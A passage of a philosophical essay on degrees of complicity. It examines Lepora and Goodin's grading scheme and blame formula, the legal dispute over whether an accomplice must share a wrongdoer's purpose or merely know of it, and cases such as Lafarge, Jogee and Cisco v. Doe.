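Nefsky's account covers overdetermination while the outcome is still open, but it fails when a replacement is certain to bring about the outcome anyway. Asker illustrates this with people bailing out a sinking ship that has infallible pumps, which will start automatically just before it is too late. If the passengers bail fast enough, they cause the ship to stay afloat, but their bailing is superfluous because the ship was never going to sink. If the rival who would replace George is as reliable as the pumps, George's research is superfluous too. Real rivals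 are less reliable, so his work could still help to produce the weapon.

Parfit's smallest set also has trouble with George's case. The weapon would be made without George's research, because the rival would do the work instead. If we change only what these two men do, preventing the weapon requires both to refuse, so the set counts the rival among those who produced it, even though he never entered the laboratory. Petersson's causal test for membership leaves the rival out, as the amended NESS test does. With Petersson's test, the set principle includes both George and an airman whose bombs fed the fire, even if it was certain that others would have been enough. But it includes them because of what they contributed, and a consequentialist still has to explain why that contribution should count against them when its victims would have been no better off without it.

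## How can degrees of complicity be measured?

A causal test of complicity links many people to a wrong. At the metal-plating firm, it may link both the cook and the payroll clerk to the dumping, though hardly anyone would think them equally involved. Lepora and Goodin deal with this by treating complicity as a matter of degree. They require only a contribution that might matter, a condition many people meet, and then grade how much that contribution counts against each person.

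### Who gets a grade

The grades apply only to people in the middle of a wider range of involvement. At one end are people who have an unsavoury connection to a wrongdoer but no effect on what he does. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, calls them "shady" non-contributors. They may connive at a wrong by overlooking it, condone it afterwards, consort with the wrongdoer or merely stay close to him. A neighbour who knows about a burglary and keeps quiet is a non-contributor if his silence changes nothing. But if the burglars rob another house because they know he won't report them, he has contributed to the second burglary and is complicit in it.

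Contributors help bring about a wrong without committing it themselves. Some connive, condone, consort or stay close, as the neighbour did when his silence encouraged the second burglary. Others are collaborators, who fit their actions to the wrongdoer's plan, like a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. Lepora and Goodin use "complicity simpliciter", or plain complicity, for all other contributions.

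Co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong, are at the far edge. They include conspirators, who make the plan together, and co-operators, who do different jobs under a plan they share. On the summary's reading, the lookout and the getaway driver in a gang of bank robbers are co-operators, so they are robbers themselves and not merely helpers. One person can also have two positions at once. Someone who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery.

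### Counting the routes

To grade complicity, Lepora and Goodin first ask whether the wrong could have happened without the contribution. A contribution is definitely essential if it is necessary on every way the wrong might come about, such as smuggling a rifle past security to an assassin who can get a weapon in no other way. It is potentially essential if it is necessary on at least one way. Their example is a back-up assassin who will fire only if the first assassin's gun jams. Even if the gun works and she never fires, her contribution is potentially essential, because Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by what people could reasonably expect when they acted. Each of the four marksmen whose bullets reach the heart together also makes a potentially essential contribution, since the other three guns might have jammed.

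Some possible course of events can usually make a contribution matter, so Lepora and Goodin count only possibilities that are reasonably close to what could happen. They also need a way to distinguish someone who would matter in most of those possibilities from someone who would matter in very few. Centrality is their measure of this:

centrality = total probability of the routes on which the contribution is necessary ÷ total probability of all the routes

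Suppose a gang will steal a painting in one of three ways. There is a 0.5 chance that they go through the skylight, a 0.3 chance that they bribe a guard and a 0.2 chance that they use a forged pass. The engineer who installed the gallery's alarm sells them her drawings of it. They need the drawings for the skylight and the pass, but not for the bribe, because the guard would switch the alarm off. The three probabilities add up to 1, so her centrality is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

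Suppose that a former colleague would sell them the same drawings if she refused. He will be abroad in August, the only month the pass would work, so he could replace her for the skylight but not for the pass. Her drawings are necessary only on the pass route, and her centrality falls to 0.2. If the colleague is only 90 per cent reliable, the skylight route divides into a 0.45 chance that he would have stepped in and a 0.05 chance that he wouldn't, which makes her centrality 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. Having a ready substitute lowers her grade considerably, but not to zero.

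Her centrality would be zero if the colleague were certain to replace her on every route. Lepora and Goodin would then have to say that she was not complicit at all, even though the gang had her drawings. They could reply, correctly, that no one is ever quite certain to step in, but her grade would still be close to zero. A reviewer of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* describes a similar case, in which someone sells an assassin a rifle while other dealers are ready to sell him a similar one. The reviewer says that the seller makes a difference to the killing in one sense but not in another. Centrality measures only whether the killing depended on the seller, while the NESS test counts the rifle he sold as a cause, however many other dealers there were.

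Overdetermination can lower the score even faster. The example here uses the armourers who each load one of the firing squad's rifles, because the marksmen are probably co-principals. Each rifle has an independent one in ten chance of jamming. With only one rifle, the prisoner cannot die unless it fires, so its armourer's centrality is 1. With two, an armourer's work is necessary only when his own rifle fires and the other jams. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance that at least one rifle fires is 0.99, so his centrality is 0.09 / 0.99, or about 0.09. With four rifles it is about 0.0009.

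An officer could therefore reduce his armourers' scores almost to zero by adding rifles, much as Budolfson's farmers could clear their customers by breeding surplus animals. This is awkward for Lepora and Goodin, because they introduced potential essentiality partly to deal with harms that many people cause together. They establish that each of the four armourers is complicit, but only barely if centrality is a large part of the grade.

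We could instead count the cases in which the armourer's rifle is one of the causes of the prisoner's death under the NESS test. The rifle is a cause whenever it fires, and it fires in about nine-tenths of the cases in which the prisoner dies, even when there are four rifles. But an armourer nobody could replace would get the same score as one whom a dozen colleagues could replace. It's hard to see how one number could measure both how often the rifle is a cause and how easily the armourer could be replaced.

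A contributor's centrality depends on how the wrong is described, though not on how finely the routes to it are divided, because the probabilities of the smaller routes add up to the same total. If nobody could replace the engineer, her centrality is 0.7 when the wrong is stealing the painting, but 1 when the wrong is breaking into the gallery. The skylight is then the only route, since a bribed guard or a forged pass would get the gang through the door without a break-in. Similarly, a single aircraft was probably not necessary for Dresden to burn, but each was necessary for a raid by exactly those thousand aircraft. Lepora and Goodin need an independent reason for choosing one description over another.

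### How near, how fixed and how late

Centrality doesn't measure how likely the wrong is. Suppose the chance that the gang will steal the painting is only one in a hundred. The three routes then have probabilities of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002, but the engineer's centrality is still 0.007 ÷ 0.01 = 0.7, the same as if the theft were certain.

Proximity also helps to measure complicity. A contribution is closer to the wrong when fewer further choices and chances lie between them, regardless of physical distance. The person who fires a rifle is closer to the killing than the person who bought the rifle. Lepora and Goodin think that a contributor is less responsible when many steps remain, because the wrong is less certain to follow. If that is the reason, counting steps is a rough guide at best. Ten steps that each have a 99 per cent chance of going ahead leave about a 90 per cent chance that the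 wrong will happen, whereas two steps that each have a 50 per cent chance leave only a 25 per cent chance.

Judging a contribution by its proximity to the wrong can understate the importance of early acts. Considering irreversibility, which is how far a contribution locks in the later steps, partly corrects for this. Suppose an official signs a deportation order that nobody can revoke, weeks before the train leaves. Many other people have yet to play their parts, but he has done more to settle the outcome than his place in the sequence suggests. His act also leaves them fewer real choices, so irreversibility is hard to separate from proximity. Both seem to estimate how likely the wrong becomes once someone has acted, so giving a contribution points for each may count the same thing twice.

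Of the dimensions of complicity, timing looks least like a scale. Nobody can contribute to a wrong that is already over, but Lepora and Goodin point out that condoning it may help a wrongful practice continue, and so contribute to future wrongs. Mellema's reviewer would go further and abandon the idea of complicity after the fact. The reviewer thinks someone who hides a murderer is complicit in the murderer's evasion of justice, a second wrong that isn't yet complete. On this view, we use timing to identify which wrong a person contributed to, and must then grade that contribution on the other dimensions.

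### Plans and purposes

Suppose two scientists work on a nuclear bomb. One helped draw up the plan for building it, and the other does a technical job for the pay, following a specification somebody else wrote. Lepora and Goodin call the first a plan-maker and the second a plan-taker. They hold that both are complicit in producing weapons of mass destruction but have very different roles. A plan-taker may still be indispensable, so a person's role in planning is distinct from the centrality of their contribution.

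Plan-takers also differ in their responsiveness. Some adopt the plan as their own, keep an eye on what the others are doing and adjust when something goes wrong. Others merely accept it. They do exactly what it lays down, and may carry on doing so even when they can see that this will defeat its purpose. An employee who works strictly to the letter of instructions that he knows to be mistaken is less useful to a wrongdoer than one who points out the mistake. (He might seem lazier, but on this scale that's to his credit.)

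Finally, there is shared purpose, which is how far the accomplice wants what the principal wants and acts from that aim. An accomplice can have the aim without acting from it. For example, the gallery's guard might hate its owner and love to see the painting stolen, but take the bribe because he is in debt, and he would have taken it whatever he felt about the owner. He shares the gang's purpose, but it isn't clear that he acts from it. Lepora and Goodin therefore think a purpose can be more or less shared.

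An earlier paper, *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum 2011), treats shared purpose in more detail and gives complicity only two dimensions, assistance and shared intention. A torturer who turns a switch intends to make the current flow, cause the prisoner pain and get information out of him. On Lepora and Millum's view, an accomplice is more complicit the more of the wrongful intentions she shares. They illustrate assistance with two psychologists who examine a prisoner and know that the torturers will read their notes. One records an anxiety disorder and the other an extreme fear of spiders. The second psychologist is more complicit because the torturers can use that fear, even if her report is just as accurate and she wants the prisoner tortured no more than her colleague does.

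### Two workers and a formula

Lepora and Goodin combine these dimensions with the badness of the wrong and the accomplice's responsibility for contributing to it. The online summary gives their formula as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, and whether she knew or should have known that she was contributing and that what she contributed to was wrong. If any of these three conditions is missing, responsibility is zero and so is the total, which is why the teller at gunpoint isn't to blame for opening the vault. Contribution covers centrality and the other dimensions except shared purpose, though the summary doesn't include a rule for combining them.

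"Badness" refers to the wrong itself, regardless of how much the person who committed it is to blame. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, because he killed someone, but he acted under duress. If an accomplice like Sam could be no more to blame than a principal like Jim, Jim's duress would limit Sam's blame too. Lepora and Goodin avoid this by basing Sam's blame on the badness of the killing, so Sam can be more to blame than Jim.

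Two characters from Lepora and Millum's adaptation of Williams's story about the chemist can illustrate the formula. George takes a job at a chemical weapons factory as a last resort to pay his bills. Henry takes the same job because he wants chemical warfare to become more effective. If we score each factor from 0 to 1, both men might get 1 for full responsibility, 0.9 for a very bad wrong and 0.2 for a modest contribution. George doesn't share the factory's purpose, so he gets 0 for that factor, while Henry gets 0.8.

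George: (1 × 0.9 × 0.2) + (1 × 0) = 0.18

Henry: (1 × 0.9 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.8) = 0.98

Henry comes out more than five times as blameworthy as George. But we don't have to measure badness from 0 to 1. If we use a scale from 0 to 10, the badness becomes 9, George gets 1.8 and Henry gets 2.6. Henry is now less than one and a half times as blameworthy as George, although we have changed only the scale.

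The choice of scale can change who is more to blame. Suppose the factory's chief engineer shares none of its aims but contributes far more than Henry does, say 0.9. She scores 0.81 on the first scale, which makes her less to blame than Henry, but 8.1 on the second, about three times his score. To choose between the scales, we'd have to know how much enthusiasm for chemical warfare is as bad as a given amount of help with it, which the formula doesn't include.

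So the numbers are only illustrations. The formula is still useful for comparing people who differ in one respect, or in several respects that all count against the same person. Henry is worse than George on either scale because he is worse in one way and no better in any other. The book's abstract describes the formula as a "decision heuristic" (*On complicity and compromise*), which seems about right. A reviewer finds the framework "a bit clunky" but thinks it will help people and organisations work through their predicaments (*On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*). Lepora and Millum had said that no formula can determine what a doctor in such a predicament should do.

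### Victor joins the party

The second half of the formula doesn't include contribution, so someone who shares a wrongdoer's purpose but contributes nothing to the wrong still seems to get some blame for it.

Lepora and Goodin can block this result. They apply the formula only to people who at least might have contributed. The responsibility in the formula is also responsibility for contributing, which someone who didn't contribute can't have. They add that someone whose involvement has no effect may still have acted badly, but isn't to blame for it as a form of complicity.

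Lepora's earlier paper, written with Millum, allows for complicity without a causal contribution. Lepora and Millum imagine that Victor joins a neo-Nazi party and does nothing to further the racist violence it incites. They think we may judge him complicit in the violence anyway, because his membership signifies that he shares the party's goals. They say the same of a doctor who agrees to attend a waterboarding session and never has to intervene, since her presence looks like approval. The book requires a possible causal contribution, so it would not count Victor as complicit unless his joining might encourage somebody.

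If there is even a very slight chance that Victor encourages someone, his contribution rises from zero to, say, 0.001, and his enthusiasm counts in full. With the numbers we gave Henry, Victor's blame for complicity jumps from nothing to just over 0.8. It is odd that such a small chance of encouraging someone should make so large a difference to how complicit he is. Lepora and Goodin could answer that we were entitled to blame him for his enthusiasm all along, and that only the name for the blame has changed. That makes the jump less alarming, but it also suggests that the second half of the formula measures how bad it is to want what the wrongdoer wants, rather than complicity.

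The second half also leaves out the badness of the wrong. Taken literally, it implies that fully sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much to an accomplice's blame as fully sharing the purpose of a massacre. The simplest repair is to multiply shared purpose by badness too. This is close to Lepora and Millum's proposal, which first combines assistance and shared intention into a degree of complicity, then makes blame depend on that degree and on how bad the wrong was.

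### Pilots and mechanics

Lepora and Goodin do not grade co-principals, because doing wrong is worse, other things being equal, than contributing to someone else's wrong. But this makes the assessment depend heavily on where the boundary between co-principals and contributors lies. A mechanic who fuelled one bomber for the Dresden raid gets a grade, and his centrality is probably tiny. The pilot who flew it gets no grade because, as a co-principal, he bears full responsibility for the raid along with the other pilots, even though he could not have taken off without the fuel.

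The boundary between contributors and co-principals is harder to find in other cases. In the online summary, a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm is a contributor to whatever harm people do with it, while consultants who install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. The consultants are certainly nearer to the harm and know more about it, but those are differences of degree. It isn't obvious why installing the database is part of tracking people when it could equally be help with tracking them.

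The scheme allows us to grade co-principals on dimensions other than the size of their contribution. Lepora and Goodin say that co-operators may be plan-makers or plan-takers, and that even people who commit a wrong together may have different purposes. We could count every co-principal's contribution as complete and let responsibility and shared purpose vary. A frightened conscript would then be less to blame than a keen volunteer in the same formation. But this would still treat each of a thousand crews as though it had burned the city by itself, the result Gilbert found too harsh in Kutz's theory.

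### Feeding the camps

Lepora and Goodin's longest real example comes from Rwanda, and they had already discussed it in *Grading Complicity in Rwandan Refugee Camps* (2011). More than two million people fled the country in 1994, during and after the genocide of the Tutsi, many of them to vast camps in Zaire and other neighbouring countries. The Rwandan army, which had taken part in the genocide, came with them. Its commanders took charge of the camps, diverted aid, trained recruits, killed opponents and used civilians as human shields. In July 1994, cholera broke out among 850,000 refugees at Goma, and by Lepora and Goodin's figures it killed more than 80,000 people in ten days. Aid agencies could either stay and strengthen the commanders, or withdraw and leave people to die.

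*On complicity and compromise* treats the use of civilians as human shields, not the earlier genocide, as the principal wrong. The commanders planned it and carried it out, so they were co-principals. Radio journalists who approved of it and spread propaganda for it were co-operators. The government of Zaire let the soldiers bring heavy weapons across the border but did not itself hide behind refugees, so Lepora and Goodin classify it as a collaborator.

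The aid agencies are harder to classify, but they come under plain complicity. Lepora and Goodin think that the agencies as organisations can't be described as conniving, although one nurse's remark that she closed her eyes and treated people sounds like connivance. The agencies knew that they had to work through the commanders, and knew or should have known that the commanders would take some of the supplies. Unlike collaborators, they didn't adopt the commanders' plan.

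Lepora and Goodin then grade particular acts. They judge that setting up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians was definitely essential, because the commanders could not otherwise have hidden among refugees or controlled their food. It was also close to irreversible, because soldiers who had settled in were practically impossible to remove, and everyone who entered had automatically received refugee status and its legal protection. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, made matters worse by letting the camp leaders draw up the lists for distributing food and choose the 300 people it hired to improve security.

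Handing out food and water during the epidemic gets a lower grade. It was potentially essential only if the commanders diverted supplies for military purposes and, in some possible scenario, couldn't have achieved those purposes without the supplies. The second condition raises the same problem as in the case of the armourers. When many agencies were bringing in supplies, the commanders could probably have managed without any one agency's share. Each agency's centrality was then low, and more agencies would have made it lower still. Yet Lepora and Goodin say that the arrival of so many agencies increased the commanders' power. Their grades for single agencies don't capture this increase very well.

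The agencies' grades don't settle whether they should have stayed. Lepora and Goodin think that providing medical and logistical help was acceptable at the height of the epidemic, because its benefits outweighed the wrong of contributing to the abuse. At other times, an agency should refuse if the harm from its complicity would overwhelm the good it could do directly. They also hold that failing in a special duty increases blame, so a lifeguard who lets a bather drown is more to blame than other swimmers who do. The formula in the online summary has no term for such duties, though they might matter a good deal in judging UNHCR, which was supposed to deny refugee status to war criminals and didn't.

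### The doctor and the prisoner

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published three responses to the book in 2017. Calain, in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*, praised its precision and warned that readers new to humanitarian ethics may be disconcerted to find aid work among its examples of complicity. Jonathan Marks wrote about the ethics of compromise. The philosopher Henry Shue raised a more direct objection about doctors who treat prisoners between sessions of torture.

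Lepora and Millum argue that a doctor who treats a prisoner who is being tortured is inevitably complicit, since the torturers also want him treated. But they hold that her degree of complicity is low if she treats him because he asks her to, since she then shares little of the torturers' purpose. Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, accepts that it can be right to contribute to a wrong without sharing its purpose if one can reasonably expect to lessen the victims' suffering. He doubts that this applies to the mainly psychological torture the CIA developed. That kind of torture aims to make the prisoner regress to a compliant state, so the doctor can't take his requests as authentic. The authorities also keep him disoriented and wouldn't let him form a stable relationship with any one doctor, which makes his wishes even harder to understand. Even if she did know what he wanted, they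 control everything so completely that she could do only what they required.

In their reply, *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin accept that such a prisoner might fail the usual tests of decision-making capacity, but argue that refusing to treat him on that ground would abandon him without support. Refusing might also confirm the torturers' message that he is as helpless as a child, and so be a form of complicity in the torture. This is a strong answer to the claim that she can't trust his requests, but a weaker one to the claim that she can do only what the torturers require. If Shue is right about that, her good motives may lower her grade for shared purpose, but she can't expect her treatment to reduce the prisoner's suffering unless the torturers also want that.

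## Must an accomplice share the aim, or is knowing enough?

Lepora and Goodin hold that a doctor who treats a tortured prisoner is complicit even if she does not share the torturers' purpose. A court that requires an accomplice to share the purpose might acquit her. Such a court disagrees with Lepora and Goodin about the mental element of complicity, meaning what a person must intend, know or risk to count as complicit at all.

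Suppose a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a man who then uses it to break into a house. If the shopkeeper hates the householder and sells the crowbar so that the burglary will go ahead, the burglary is his purpose. If the customer has told him which house he will break into and when, but the shopkeeper only wants the money, the shopkeeper has knowledge without purpose.

In a third version, the customer asks whether the bar would open a back door quietly. The shopkeeper thinks the man has probably locked himself out, but sees a one in five chance that he is a burglar and sells him the bar anyway. If taking that risk was unjustified, the shopkeeper is reckless. In a fourth version, the customer asks the same question, but the shopkeeper is watching football on his phone and sells the bar without suspecting anything. If a reasonable shopkeeper would have noticed the risk, he is negligent.

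The burglar gets the same crowbar in each case, so the shopkeeper's causal contribution doesn't vary. Any difference in his complicity must come from his state of mind.

### Making the crime succeed

The classic argument for requiring a shared aim comes from Learned Hand, an American federal judge, in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, and all three knew the notes were fake. Police caught Dorsey trying to spend them, and a trial court convicted Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession. Hand's court reversed the conviction. Peoni may have foreseen that Regno would find a buyer, but he had no stake in who held the notes next. Hand thought an accomplice to a crime must "seek by his action to make it succeed".

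The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to draw on, follows Hand in requiring that an accomplice act with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. An early draft would also have covered people who knowingly gave a criminal substantial help, but the Institute dropped that provision.

Acting for money doesn't rule out having this purpose. If the burglar offers a tenth of the loot instead of £20, the shopkeeper needs the burglary to succeed to get paid, so he aims at it as a means. Courts look for this kind of stake. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court considered the owner of a telephone answering service who knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court said that inflated prices, goods with no lawful use, or sales far beyond what lawful customers would need might be evidence of a supplier's purpose.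 It found none of these in Lauria's case.

Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, gives two reasons for requiring more than knowledge. First, someone who intends an end is at least somewhat disposed to promote it, and will change his means if circumstances change. If the crowbar snapped, the shopkeeper with the grudge would bring another, while the shopkeeper who wanted £20 would do so only for another £20. Second, the law requires very little of an accomplice's conduct, since any help that could have contributed is enough, yet it convicts him of the principal's own crime. If it also required little of his mental state, someone could easily be convicted of burglary for selling a crowbar.

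Defenders of the purpose requirement also want to protect ordinary trade. A shopkeeper who had to answer for his customers' crimes might start questioning them, or turn away anyone who looked poor or foreign. This is a good argument against punishing recklessness, but a weaker one against punishing knowledge. If a customer has told the shopkeeper which house he plans to target, the shopkeeper doesn't need to investigate and can refuse to sell. Another federal court made this point in *Backun v. United States* (1940), when it held that someone who knowingly sells goods for a felonious use can be an accomplice.

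The purpose standard gives its worst result when a customer tells a gun dealer that he is about to shoot his wife, and the dealer sells him the gun just to make the sale. Under that standard, the dealer is not an accomplice. Girgis also rejects the standard as too narrow. In his view, an accomplice must intend that the other person form or keep a plan to commit the crime, and must not intend or expect the plan to fail. If a customer is losing his nerve and a shopkeeper persuades him to go ahead in order to sell him a crowbar, the shopkeeper is an accomplice, even if he doesn't care what happens once he has been paid. Girgis's account explains this case well, but it doesn't cover the gun dealer, because his customer had already made up his mind.

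Another solution is to convict the knowing seller of a lesser offence. Stewart (2014), in a survey also called *Complicity*, reports that separate offences of criminal facilitation are increasingly common, usually alongside the ordinary law of complicity. Germany instead keeps a single category for people who aid a crime but caps their sentence at three-quarters of the principal's maximum. Lawmakers need such devices because a burglary conviction alone doesn't distinguish degrees of blame. In moral argument, we can call the seller complicit and add that he is less to blame than the burglar.

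### Contributing from the outside

*Responsibility for Complicity*, a chapter of Lepora and Goodin's 2013 book, sets three minimum conditions for complicity. A person must contribute voluntarily, and must know, or be culpable for not knowing, both that they are contributing and that the other person is doing wrong. These conditions closely match the tests of responsibility in Lepora and Goodin's formula. The shopkeeper meets all three, even though he wants only his £20.

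Lepora and Goodin argue that someone who signs a cheque, knowing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people, can be complicit without intending the killing. Some people object that nobody can be morally responsible without an intention. Lepora and Goodin reply that the signer has one, because he intends to sign the cheque.

Lepora and Goodin argue that Kutz blurs the difference between participating and contributing. If I give money to a Boy Scout collecting for his troop's project, I contribute to the project without joining the troop. Similarly, the United States could lend Britain ships for its war with Germany without entering the war under a joint command. People participate by doing their part towards a shared end, but outsiders can contribute too. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing is enough for complicity and that participating is worse.

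The accusation is a little unfair, because Kutz does discuss people who facilitate a wrong without intending to promote it, but he has to treat them separately. The shopkeeper who wants his £20 isn't doing his part in a burglary, just as Kutz's careless gun dealer wasn't doing his part in the bank robbery. The Complicity Principle therefore doesn't cover the shopkeeper, though he seems to be an ordinary accomplice.

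Lepora and Goodin also argue that a principal's bad intentions affect the moral character of the help he receives. If I give Sam a match, knowing that he will use it to kill someone, his intentions "bleed into" mine, although I meant only to hand over a match. The metaphor doesn't explain much, and it may make too many people complicit. An editor might publish a cartoon knowing that extremists will attack an embassy over it. He acts voluntarily and knows that the attack is wrong, yet few of us would call him complicit in it. Lepora and Goodin could answer that he provokes the attackers without helping them. They would then need to define contribution more narrowly than as being part of what brings the wrong about.

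Calain finds it convincing, if perhaps controversial, to leave shared purpose out of the definition. The threshold is easier to accept because someone who meets the three conditions must answer for their conduct but may have a complete defence. A doctor who treats a prisoner, for example, can admit that she knowingly helped his torturers and still defend what she did. A criminal defendant who admits every element of the offence has much less room for a defence.

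### The servant with the ladder

Catholic theologians have a much older answer, which treats purpose and knowledge differently. In Alphonsus Liguori's eighteenth-century version, someone cooperates formally in a wrong if he shares the wrongdoer's bad will, and materially if he helps with the act without intending the wrong. Formal cooperation is always sinful, but material cooperation can be permissible if what the helper does isn't wrong in itself and he has a good enough reason.

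In one standard case, a servant carries a ladder so that his master can climb through a window and violate a young woman. Some writers had excused the servant if he acted out of fear of serious harm to himself, a view Pope Innocent XI condemned in 1679. Later theologians argued about how much a threatened servant could do. They generally required a stronger reason for helping when the wrong was graver, or when the help was closer to the wrong or more necessary to it. Many held that immediate material cooperation, in which the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself, is hardly better than formal cooperation.

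On this account, the shopkeeper with the grudge cooperates formally, and nothing could justify the sale. The shopkeeper who wants £20 cooperates materially, and £20 is a poor reason to help a burglar. A threat to hurt the shopkeeper's children would be a much better reason. The theologians therefore agree with Lepora and Goodin that knowingly helping a wrongdoer needs a justification. They disagree about formal cooperation, because Lepora and Goodin think sharing the wrongdoer's purpose counts against a person pro tanto, so a great enough good might outweigh it.

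The obvious difficulty is that people can describe their intentions very narrowly. The shopkeeper might say that he meant only to exchange a steel bar for money. Many theologians answer with the idea of implicit formal cooperation. If we can't make sense of what someone is doing unless he intends the wrong, then he shares in it, whatever he tells himself. A shopkeeper who spends an hour teaching the customer to force that particular back door has left himself no other explanation. (The California court in *Lauria* reasoned in much the same way about inflated prices.)

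### Judges on both sides

American courts have never settled whether an accomplice must share the aim. Girgis quotes a chronology in which the Supreme Court accepted knowledge as enough in 1870, seemed to accept it again in 1947 and rejected it in 1949, while the lower courts went back and forth for decades afterwards.

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), somebody fired a gun during a drug deal, and prosecutors charged Justus Rosemond with either firing it or helping whoever did. The Supreme Court held that a person who actively takes part in a drug deal is an accomplice to the gun offence only if he knew about the gun early enough to walk away. The Court applied this apparent knowledge standard only to active participants. It expressly left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal and doesn't care how he will use the gun.

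In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foresight is only evidence of that intention. For about thirty years, English courts had convicted people of murder if they joined in one crime and foresaw that a companion might go on to kill. The Supreme Court called this a wrong turn. A killer is guilty of murder only if he intended death or serious injury, so the old rule had demanded less of the accomplice than of the killer. Ameen Jogee had encouraged a friend, who then stabbed a man to death. At Jogee's second trial, the jury convicted him of manslaughter.

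*Jogee* probably doesn't help a shopkeeper who knows about the burglary, because intending to assist a crime isn't the same as wanting it to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), Mr Justice Devlin explained that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he is interested only in the profit. English law therefore seems to treat the shopkeeper as an accomplice if he knows about the burglary, but not if he merely sees a risk of it.

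International tribunals have divided in a similar way. In *Furundžija* (1998), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person aids and abets a crime by giving help that has a substantial effect on it, knowing that the help assists the crime. In 2013, its appeal judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, who had been chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, of aiding crimes by the Bosnian Serb forces he supplied. They required proof that he had specifically directed his aid towards the crimes and not just towards the war. Within a year, a differently composed appeal bench rejected that requirement in *Šainović* (2014) and returned to the knowledge standard.

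The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, contains both standards. Article 25(3)(c) covers people who aid a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Article 25(3)(d) covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and it is enough that they know the group intends to commit the crime. Suppose burglary were an international crime, and a shopkeeper sold a crowbar to a lone burglar, knowing his plan but wanting only the £20. The shopkeeper would seem to escape liability under (c), but oddly, he could be guilty under (d) if the buyer were a gang. The Court mostly deals with crimes by groups, so (d) may cover many of the people whom (c) leaves out.

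Civil courts have considered sellers who serve enormous numbers of people. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued three technology companies, alleging that they knew the group was using their platforms. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. The test, as a dissent in the Court's *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (2026) later quoted it, is whether the defendant "consciously and culpably" participated in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The last part of that test comes from Hand's opinion about the counterfeit notes. The companies had offered the Islamic State the same service as everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack.

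In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico alleged that gun manufacturers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers but kept supplying the trade. The Court again held unanimously that this didn't amount to aiding and abetting the dealers' illegal sales. In both cases the defendants knew that some of their customers were criminals, which is less than knowing what a particular customer is about to do.

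### The cement works and the surveillance system

Two recent cases concern companies that allegedly dealt with the wrongdoers directly. Lafarge, a French cement company, kept a factory running in northern Syria during the civil war. In 2013 and 2014, its Syrian subsidiary paid €5,593,897 to the Islamic State and two other armed groups. Some of the money was for safe passage, and some went to suppliers the groups controlled. On 13 April 2026, a Paris court convicted the company and eight people of financing terrorism.

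The managers plainly had no sympathy with the groups' ideology, but the offence doesn't require any, according to Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026). Knowing who would use the money was enough. The judges rejected the defence that the groups had extorted the payments. They found that the company could have closed the factory and that it profited from the arrangement, which even helped it against Turkish competitors, according to Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026). The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. But the defendants' purposes did affect what happened to them. The court declined to put most of them on the register of terrorist offenders because they hadn't embraced terrorism.

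The company and its eight co-defendants are appealing the verdict, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026). The verdict was for financing terrorism, which is a separate offence from complicity under French law. Under the Court of Cassation's *Decision* (2021), financing terrorism is an offence whether or not a terrorist act follows, so a company could be guilty of it when there was no further wrong to be complicit in.

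Lafarge is also under investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity, and the French courts had to decide whether complicity requires a shared purpose or only knowledge. An appeal court threw out the charge in 2019, reasoning that Lafarge had paid the Islamic State to keep its factory open and that this didn't show any intention to be associated with the group's crimes. The Court of Cassation disagreed. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Historic victory before French Supreme Court on the indictment of multinational Lafarge*, it held that knowingly transferring millions of dollars to an organisation with a solely criminal purpose is enough for complicity. Opinio Juris' *Multinational Lafarge Facing Unprecedented Charges for International Crimes* (2022) reports that the Paris appeal court upheld the charge in May 2022.

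In the American case, members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had built a surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to track down and torture believers. They also alleged that Cisco's brochures described its technology as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong. If so, Cisco might count as an accomplice even under Hand's test, because it offered the system as a way of carrying out the persecution.

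The US Supreme Court never had to decide whether knowing is enough. On 23 June 2026, it held by six votes to three that judges may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law under which foreigners had sued over human rights abuses. It also held, by eight to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act lets victims sue people who subject them to torture but not people who aid the torturers. The majority reasoned that such lawsuits might damage foreign relations and that only Congress should create them. The plaintiffs lost before their allegations were tested at trial, so the decision does not show whether Cisco was complicit.

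So a person can be legally guilty without being morally complicit, and morally complicit without being legally guilty. A court may have good reasons to turn a victim away that are unrelated to what the defendant did. The Paris judges refused to admit individual victims as parties to the Lafarge case because French law treats the financing of terrorism as an injury only to the general interest. Yet it would be very strange to tell a former employee who drove through Islamic State checkpoints to reach the factory that Lafarge had wronged her no more than it wronged an ordinary resident of France.

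### "I'd rather not hear"

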